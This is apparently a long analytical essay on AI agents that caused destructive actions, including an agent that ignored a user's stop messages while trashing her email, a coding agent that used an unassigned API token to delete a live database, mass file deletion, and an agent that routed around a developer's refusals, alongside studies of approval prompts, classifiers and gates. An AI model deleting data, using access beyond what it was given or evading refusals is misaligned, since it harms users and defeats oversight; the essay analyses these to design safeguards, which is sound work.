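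For this inbox, the simplest protection would have been read-only access, which Gmail allows users to grant. The agent only needed to read the messages to suggest what to delete, unlike in the other accounts, where it was archiving messages. Yue could have read the suggestions and then deleted the messages herself, or given the agent wider access for that step. This would have taken her a few minutes and required no watching. Read-only access would not have removed every risk. Tom's Hardware reports that people responding to Yue's post warned her that an email could contain a prompt injection, and an agent with other tools might then leak what it had read.

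### Whether the emails were lost

Neither Yue's published posts nor the news reports say whether she got the messages back. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to "data loss", but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and gives no evidence that the loss was permanent.

The deletion was probably not permanent. The agent's commands refer to trashing the messages, and Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, where users can restore them, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Administrators of an organisation's accounts have another 25 days, though that would not have helped with a personal inbox. Yue posted about the deletion promptly, so she had most of the recovery window left. The main task would have been separating the messages the agent deleted from those she had deleted herself. The agent's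 transcript could have helped, because OpenClaw keeps the full version on disk even after compaction.

If so, this was a reversible mistake that Yue could hardly have failed to notice. With d and s both close to 1, the formula gives watching almost no value, and her run to the Mac mini mainly saved some time restoring messages. She still had good reason to run, because the agent was ignoring her and she could not know whether it would empty the trash next. Google offers a level of access that lets a program move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently. A user who had granted only that access would know that the trashed messages could be restored for the full 30 days.

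A smaller mistake could have done more lasting harm. If the agent had trashed 20 messages instead of hundreds, the inbox would have looked normal, and Yue might not have noticed they were gone until Gmail had permanently deleted them. A notice from the mail program about the trashed messages, with a button to restore them, would have protected her without anyone watching the agent.

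## The database deleted in nine seconds

Yue's agent worked through her inbox over several minutes, so a working stop command would have saved some of the messages. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had no chance to step in partway, because a coding agent deleted its live database with a single command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS got the data back two days later because its hosting company could still restore a copy.

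### From a routine task to a deleted volume

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a statement that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes. When it found login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.

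To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one command containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the ID of the volume that held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

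Railway did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that customers who delete a volume in the company's dashboard must confirm and then have 48 hours to change their minds. The API, through which programs send instructions, had neither safeguard.

Crane says Railway's customers could not limit a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, but that Crane's had the widest access possible. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to choose. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab describes no token limited to managing web addresses, so a token that could manage the live site's addresses could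 probably have deleted its database too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But Crane says the rules did exist, and like Yue's instruction to wait, they were only text for the model to follow.

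### How the data came back

Crane believed the backups were gone too. Railway stored them on the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

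Railway says the backups only looked unavailable because the deletion had also removed them from the dashboard. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up their own. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*) that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed on Sunday that he had it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway has not made clear which kind of backup it used.

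The restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS waited about two days for it. Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the formula for expected loss, d was 1 because the mistake was impossible to miss. The recoverable share s was close to 1 for the data but lower for the loss as a whole, because restoring a booking on Sunday does not help a customer who needed the car on Saturday.

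Another customer had made the same API call eleven days earlier, with a worse result. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) explains that two volumes were in conflict and the customer deleted the wrong one. When the customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot of the data, an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and that attention may have helped him.

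### What a watcher could have seen

Once the command reached Railway, closing Cursor would have stopped the agent but not the deletion, which was running on Railway's computers, so k was zero from then on. A watcher would have had to read the command, understand it and press stop before the agent sent it. Even a watcher who read it in time might have let it through, because the command identified the volume only by a string of characters beginning "3d2c42fb" and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data.

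The earlier steps offered a better chance to intervene, although Crane does not say how long they took. The mismatched login details were a routine problem. The decision to delete a volume was more alarming, but a watcher who, like the agent, believed the volume belonged to staging might have accepted it. The clearest warning was the search for a token. A watcher could have objected without knowing which volume was which, as long as they knew the agent was about to use a credential nobody had given it for this task. But coding agents open many files, so one more would not have looked unusual.

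Agents seem to try other credentials fairly often. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models restricted access to test databases that contained an administrator's password. The models came across the password in 106 trials and used it in 24, almost always after the database had refused a request. In one task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials.

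An action gate could check for this warning sign by pausing the agent whenever a command contained a credential that the user had not assigned to the task. At PocketOS, the agent would then have waited for an answer, however fast it had written the command.

### When deletion takes 103 seconds

Someone watching an agent live has a better chance of limiting the damage when it takes longer. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The developer made the claim in a Reddit post and later removed the post, so the details are unconfirmed.

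According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live files.

If the agent deleted 48,000 files at a steady rate, it deleted about 466 a second. The table shows what stopping the agent would have saved, with time measured from the first deletion.

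| Stop takes effect after | Files lost | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 4,700 | 90% |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 | 71% |
| 60 seconds | about 28,000 | 42% |
| 103 seconds | about 48,000 | 0% |

Ten seconds is not long for a person to notice a problem, decide that it is not part of the job, and stop it. The web agent in the CowCorpus recordings took 12 or 13 seconds for each action. In that time, this agent would have deleted about 6,000 files. The person would also have to end the deletion already running, which Yue's messages failed to do.

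Noticing the problem would have been the harder part. Rebuilding a test environment normally involves deleting old files, so anyone watching would have expected a deletion command. If the command named only the test folder, it would have looked the same whether or not the folder contained links to live files. A confirmation prompt showing that command would not have revealed the links either. A program that checked for links first, or listed the files it was about to delete, could have exposed the problem.

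The steady rate is an assumption, and the files were not equally valuable. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can undo changes, and the file history could not be recovered. If the agent reached the repository in the first few seconds, stopping it after ten would have saved 90% of the files but not the history needed to restore the rest. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. A recent copy on another computer would have protected most of the work whether or not anyone was watching.

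### Narrower credentials and a question before deletion

At PocketOS, a narrower token would have prevented the deletion even though the model ignored its rules. But limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent every kind of deletion. Kaya and colleagues tested logins that could not remove or empty whole tables in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Agents lost original records in 21 of 432 trials with these logins, the same number as with unrestricted ones, because they could still delete individual rows. In some trials, an agent that failed to empty a table deleted rows from it instead. A narrow login also offers little protection if a broader one is stored in a nearby file.

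Crane wants hosting services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Requiring only the volume's name would not have been enough, since the agent could have looked it up and typed it. A text asking Crane to confirm would almost certainly have saved the database, because nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents as simulations and ran five AI models in them. When a simulated user had to confirm certain actions, the models caused no harm in 135 runs, but this user approved only what the task required, and real people are less consistent. Confirmation also hindered the work. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with it and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, although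 the two sets of tasks were not identical.

Automated scripts are another obstacle to asking first. Abdelwahab explains that customers' deployment scripts rely on Railway's API to carry out a command as soon as it arrives. If a person had to confirm every deletion, a script that tried to delete something at 3 a.m. would have to wait until someone was awake.

The service could instead warn the agent. Wang and colleagues took the simulations in which each model had most often caused harm and added a note after each tool's output, naming the hazard and its consequence. Without the note, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, but other models still did so in up to 62%. Railway could reply to a deletion request with "This volume holds the live database for all bookings" and require a second request. This would take little effort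 and might have corrected the PocketOS agent's guess about staging, but the model could still choose to delete the volume.

### A delay before deletion takes effect

A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted through the dashboard. Scripts can still send the command without waiting for a person, but the deletion becomes permanent only two days later. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with this delay he could have restored the volume that afternoon.

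A delay also protects people who would have answered yes to a prompt. The customer who had deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier meant to delete one of the two. A prompt naming "postgres-volume-vnwG" would probably not have revealed which one held the live data, but the failure that followed the deletion would have. Railway wrote in its changelog that humans, unlike agents, hesitate before a bad command, but this customer seems to have made the mistake without an agent.

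The right length for the delay depends on how soon somebody will notice the deletion. ClickHouse, a database that Kaya and colleagues tested, lets users restore a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which might have been too short even for Crane. Forty-eight hours is ample for a booking system whose users complain at once. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the recovery window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, but this helps only if somebody reads the email over the weekend.

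The delay does not cover every way of destroying data. According to a reply in *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who wipes a volume instead of deleting it cannot recover the contents. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad reported losing bookings and financial records to a command that erased data inside the database but left the volume in place. The customer asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received, but was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, and that Railway could not reverse a command inside the database unless the customer had set up backups. An agent with access to the database could run the same command.

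### Backups the agent cannot reach

A separate backup covers these cases because it works however the original was lost, but only if the agent cannot reach it. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, 392 trials with unrestricted logins ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only a backup stored beside the original data. Most of these agents had been told to remove everything that was not on a list, and the list did not include the backup. Others deleted it to free up space.

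Keeping the copy under another login protects it from the agent, and keeping it with another company also protects it from the hosting provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud, with no AI agent involved, deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper kept copies in several regions, but these did not help. It still had its data only because it had a backup with a third party.

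Restoring from a separate backup still loses whatever has changed since the last copy. If PocketOS had made a separate backup every night at 2 a.m. and the agent had deleted the database at 4 p.m., the company would have lost 14 hours of bookings instead of three months. It could probably have rebuilt those bookings from payments and emails.

The backup also has to work. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of The Challenge. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead. Wang and colleagues list the AI explanation as contradicted by that investigation, so an agent may not have been involved. According to the programme director,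 the backup system had failed and nobody could recover the edit. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to redo months of editing.

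## Approval prompts tested on 1,053 people

Crane would have had an easy decision if Railway had asked him to confirm the deletion. Most bad requests are less obvious, and a prompt helps only if the user refuses. The earlier examples set the probability of refusal, b, at 70%, and OpenAI's estimate for Operator implied about 98%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which b was 13.6%.

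### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a custom environment and answered permission prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers had changed only the displayed text, so approving it did no damage.

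Only 143 testers refused. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a setting in which a classifier (here, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe or risky) replaces the person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. They refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. The formula assumes that controls fail independently, so it overstates what a person adds after a classifier.

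Testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and they may not have known which folders mattered. Most of the prompts they saw were routine. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

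Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a decision to make auto mode the default, and the commands may have resembled those its classifier is built to block. Different commands could easily have changed the 89%, but they seem unlikely to have raised the testers' 13.6% to anywhere near the 70% assumed earlier, because the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, where the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

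### What users do in practice

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which request was bad.

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. In those sessions, the probability a that a prompt appears is close to zero, no matter how carefully the user would have read it.

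Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions its safety system had flagged from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

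Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. The comparison also includes only sessions that the safety system flagged. If the system flagged 10 in 1,000 manual sessions but 30 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the published percentages would imply 0.63 serious cases per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

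### Would asking less often be enough?

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% suggests that people would refuse dangerous commands more often if software showed them fewer prompts. But even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. If all testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers might still have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, in which case people who rarely see prompts would refuse more than 17% of the time.

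*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a way to reduce approval prompts with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

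The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who used them stopped fewer unwanted actions. Judging by their 140 rules, there were 35 people in this group. They faced 245 unwanted actions in total and stopped about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for people who were asked to approve every action and 54% for the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

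Prompting these people less often did not make them more careful. Yan cautions that the three arrangements differed in several ways, so the lower number of prompts may not have caused the worse results. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had dealt with the risk.

The 60% is also far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although that group had to answer a prompt for every action. Yan's participants judged everyday actions instead of shell commands, and had practised on examples beforehand. Seven of their 18 prompts deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Someone who has just refused two requests has a reason to read the next one, which may be why the results differ so much. Most of a real agent's prompts are harmless, so in this respect they are probably more like Anthropic's.

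Users do push back on other questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it does mean they don't approve automatically when the question is about the work itself and they have a real choice to make.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time. Almost half believed they read permission requests carefully, which seems inconsistent with how Anthropic's testers behaved, though these were different people.

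The evidence against approval prompts is strongest for frequent prompts about technical commands that are nearly always safe. It is much weaker for rare questions such as "Send $4,000 to an account you have never paid before?", because nobody in these studies had to answer one. But the studies do show that displaying a prompt does not guarantee that it works.

### Eight prompts in a thousand actions

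In Anthropic's February 2026 study, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those calls, a user would see about one prompt every 125 actions. The user would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 6,250 actions, compared with 50 if the agent asked before every action.

The software must also classify the other 992 actions as harmless, and even a small error rate across that many actions adds many prompts. The next table assumes that the software catches all eight irreversible actions. The two false-alarm rates come from Claude Code's classifier, with and without its slower second check. That classifier looks for danger in general, so the rates are only a guide.

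| Harmless actions that also trigger a prompt | Prompts per 1,000 actions | Prompts about an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 100% |
| 0.4% | 12 | 67% |
| 8.5% | 92 | 9% |

In the last row, the user would answer ten prompts about harmless actions for every one about an irreversible action. Most of the irreversible actions would also be correct, since sending an email is irreversible even when the email is exactly what the user wanted.

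The figure of eight per 1,000 depends heavily on the sample, which included a lot of software engineering, where an agent may read and edit dozens of files before it does anything permanent. Anthropic also sampled individual calls, so agents that make hundreds of calls in one job count for more than agents that finish in three. An assistant that sends messages in five of every 100 actions would need at least 50 prompts per 1,000.

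The labels are uncertain too, because a call's context might not show whether a backup existed. The deletion at PocketOS looked permanent until Railway restored the data. Some of the calls may also have been tests that affected nothing real.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so Anthropic interprets the rise as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise may partly reflect users changing their settings, because Claude Code at that time asked for approval of every action by default.

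People also appeared to be less involved in harder work, taking part in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. The agent partly made up for this by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which people seem to take more seriously than requests for approval.

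Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so this conclusion suits its interests, but Yan's study and the experiment with paid testers also give it some support, only part of which is independent.

### How a gate selects actions

In early summer 2026, most products still handled permissions poorly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user often or to have a model review actions in ways the user could neither see nor control. A better system would need a clear basis for deciding which actions need a person's approval.

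Magentic-UI, the research interface from Microsoft, sorts actions by whether someone can reverse them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, explain that its developers give every type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The agent must ask the user.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The agent goes ahead.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether to ask.

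The fixed labels are predictable and need no judgement during the task. They are also coarser than Waghmare and Sufi's five-class scale, and most of the difficult cases fall in the middle group, where a click can open a menu or place an order. If the model mistakes "Place order" for an ordinary button, no prompt appears. Operator has the same weakness, since its model asked in 92% of the cases that required it. The gate still sends every upload to the user, even if the model would have considered it safe.

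Claude Code chooses which actions to check in a similar way, but a classifier usually does the checking instead of a person. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those changes later in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, go to the classifier.

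The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions. If it flags an action, the model evaluates that action again, reasoning step by step. This second stage lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward approval, and the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain a prompt injection. More than twenty rules describe what to block. They cover irreversible destruction, as well as sending private data elsewhere, weakening security and skipping required checks.

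One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the events at PocketOS. An agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The classifier would block this because the tokens might belong to a different task. PocketOS was using another company's editor, so its agent ran without this classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. The request sounds like permission but doesn't mention overwriting anything. A user who read the approval prompt would know whether they had meant to allow that.

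When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without an interface, it stops because there is nobody to ask.

This fallback brings in a person when something is probably wrong, so they should be more likely to refuse than in a stream of routine prompts. But they then have to review harmless actions too, so fatigue could return in a long session. Refusing one action also doesn't necessarily end the attempt. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new way respected his refusals.

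The classifier's results change the comparison with live watching. In the earlier example of a message that someone has already read, an error costs $200, the expected loss without a check is $10 per task, and a watcher costs $5. The next table uses Anthropic's figures, which come from computer commands, so the rates for emails could be quite different. The last column shows how much an error would have to cost for adding a watcher to pay for itself.

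| Check before the message goes out | Wrong messages stopped | Saved per task | Error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, as assumed earlier | 63% | $6.30 | $900 |
| Prompt, with 13.6% refusals | 12% | $1.22 | $380 |
| Classifier, with 17% missed | 83% | $8.30 | $2,000 |
| Classifier, with 11% missed | 89% | $8.90 | $3,000 |

If people refuse as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, a prompt replaces much less of the watcher's work than was assumed in the reply to the argument. A good classifier replaces more of that work than a prompt does. The last two thresholds are probably too low, because they are based on the assumption that a watcher would spot the classifier's misses as well as other errors, and the testers were worse at spotting those misses.

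Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow that advice must now remember to do so, because the software no longer asks them about each change.

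### When someone wrongly blames the agent

Sometimes the bad instruction comes from a person. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely blames their correct work for a fault. In one task, a team leader complains of a mismatch in a website's security certificate and blames a setting that is correct. The agent can't see the proof, which is on another company's system, but it can see that no replacement certificate exists and that removing the setting would cut off secure connections to the site. The right response is to leave the setting alone and ask for more information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the problem and deleted the setting anyway.

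The study used 365 such tasks. Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting how many failed. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, false blame led to damage in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. Some of the stronger models often caused damage after finding the evidence that supported their earlier work, so more information would not necessarily have stopped them.

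The researchers then tried three remedies on two of the more vulnerable models, each running in four different agent programs.

| Remedy | Runs with damage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | – |
| Written rule: no reversal of verified work without new evidence | 13.2% | 69% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 72% |
| Gate that acts only after signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 74% |

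The gate on irreversible actions blocked deletions, rollbacks and similar steps until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the step a second time. More false confessions remained with the gate than with the written rule, but the gate made it harder for an agent to act on them.

The written rule did almost as well, unlike Yue's instruction to wait, which her agent ignored. Each task had at most three stages, so the agent had less opportunity to lose the rule than Yue's agent had in a huge inbox. The rule also told the agent what evidence to look for, not just to be careful.

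Every accusation in the study was false, so delaying a reversal was always right. In practice some accusations are true, and a gate would then delay a necessary repair. The study does not measure the harm from such delays. It also does not show how real people would respond when asked to confirm. The team leader who blames the certificate setting would quite likely approve its deletion, since they already believe it is the cause. They would have a reason to refuse only if they saw in the prompt that the website would lose its secure connections.

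### What a prompt must show

People can refuse a mistaken action only if the prompt reveals the mistake. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two passengers have that name. The prompt "Cancel Sophia Silva's reservation?" matches the request, so even a careful user would approve it. The agent may not notice the problem either.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest on 16 tasks like this one. The action was irreversible, and the researchers varied what the agent's search returned. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead.

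| What the search returned | Earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models looked up the second record whenever the search results included a mention of it, and then did not go ahead. When the results contained no sign of it, better judgement could not help, and the models went ahead almost as often as when only one record existed.

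Zhao and colleagues prove this more generally. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, then any agent is equally likely to act before asking in both situations. A gate that relies on the same information lowers that probability by the same amount in each, so it could stop 60% of the wrong cancellations only by holding up 60% of the right ones too.

A prompt can avoid this limit because the user knows things that the search does not contain, such as which flight they meant. "Cancel reservation FR-5113, Lisbon, May 4?" lets the user notice the mistake even if the agent has no record of the other Sophia Silva. The prompt has to include details the user would recognise, because a reservation number alone would help about as little as the string of characters that identified PocketOS's volume.

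Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether the user can undo the action, and how. People could then save their attention for the requests that need it. The following examples, which include some invented details, apply these ideas to cases from this section and the last.

| Easy to approve by mistake | Gives the user a reason to refuse |
|---|---|
| Cancel Sophia Silva's reservation? | Cancel her flight to Lisbon on May 4? Another reservation has the same name. No refund. |
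| Delete volume 3d2c42fb? | Delete the live booking database? Your task concerns only the test copy. |
| Remove the certificate setting? | Remove the site's only certificate? Secure connections will stop, and there is no replacement. |

The facts on the right should come from the service wherever possible. PocketOS's agent wrongly identified the volume as belonging to staging, so an approval prompt written by the agent would have contained the same error.

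Showing more details can expose private data. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated online shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Listing both customers reduced these mistakes, but in roughly a third of conversations the agent then revealed the other customer's data. When the researchers hid part of each address, agents read out the other customer's street name in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

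It worked better to ask a question that customers could not answer by clicking "yes" out of habit. The shop's software asked for the customer's street and released an account only if the answer matched. Agents then never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had the name. The simulated customers knew their street and told the truth, so a real shop would still need a way to keep out impostors.

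Zhao and colleagues would also let an agent act on an uncertain record if it tells the user about the doubt while there is still time to undo the action. They tested 13 of the earlier models with a reversible action, and models that had held back before acted more often. Twelve models went ahead after a search had counted a second matching reservation. Of those, 11 mentioned it in no more than half of those runs, and a user who isn't told about it has no reason to restore the first reservation.

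## Undoing agents' actions: tests on files, databases and messages

An agent can safely act first and report any uncertainty afterwards only if the user can still undo the action, by rollback or by compensation. Tests published in 2026, mostly on small files and databases, show that an undo command can run as designed and still destroy someone's work.

### Restoring a copy, or compensating step by step

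Rollback replaces the whole current state with a saved copy, so it doesn't matter how many steps the agent took or in what order. But it works only for things the user controls. A user can't, for example, restore a hotel's booking system to an earlier state to cancel one reservation.

The usual method for services that belong to someone else is the saga pattern, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

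Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel room at a special rate for the airline's passengers, and then tries to rent a car. The rental company has no cars, and the user doesn't want the trip without one. The software cancels the room first and then the flight, and the airline charges a $40 fee. The order matters because a later step can depend on an earlier one. If the software cancelled the flight first, the hotel could withdraw the special rate and charge the full price for a room the agent still held.

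Compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website is down, the software has to record that the room is still booked and retry the cancellation later, and the free cancellation period may end in the meantime.

A user who changes their mind rarely wants to undo everything. Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and is either irreversible or compensable, meaning that another action can offset its effects. In one simulated run, the user switched an event from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight steps, compensated for one and replanned the rest. Over 144 runs with each method, this discarded 0.8 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 when the agent undid everything and started over. An AI judge scored the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

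The tools in this test were simulated, and fewer than one step per run needed undoing, so it is weak evidence of how the algorithm would handle long chains of bookings. As published, the algorithm also compensates for actions in the order the agent took them rather than in reverse, which would cause trouble with the hotel room.

### Five classes of reversibility

Exact restoration requires a full record, the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Any one of these three conditions can be missing while the others hold. If an agent removes a colleague's access to a folder, the log may record exactly what changed, but the user may have to wait for an administrator to restore the access. If the agent publishes a wrong price in an online shop, the owner has the old price and the right to restore it, but a customer may already have ordered.

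Waghmare and Sufi built these conditions into a scale and applied it to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All the conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
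| R2, compensable | A known action makes good the change at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | 18 |
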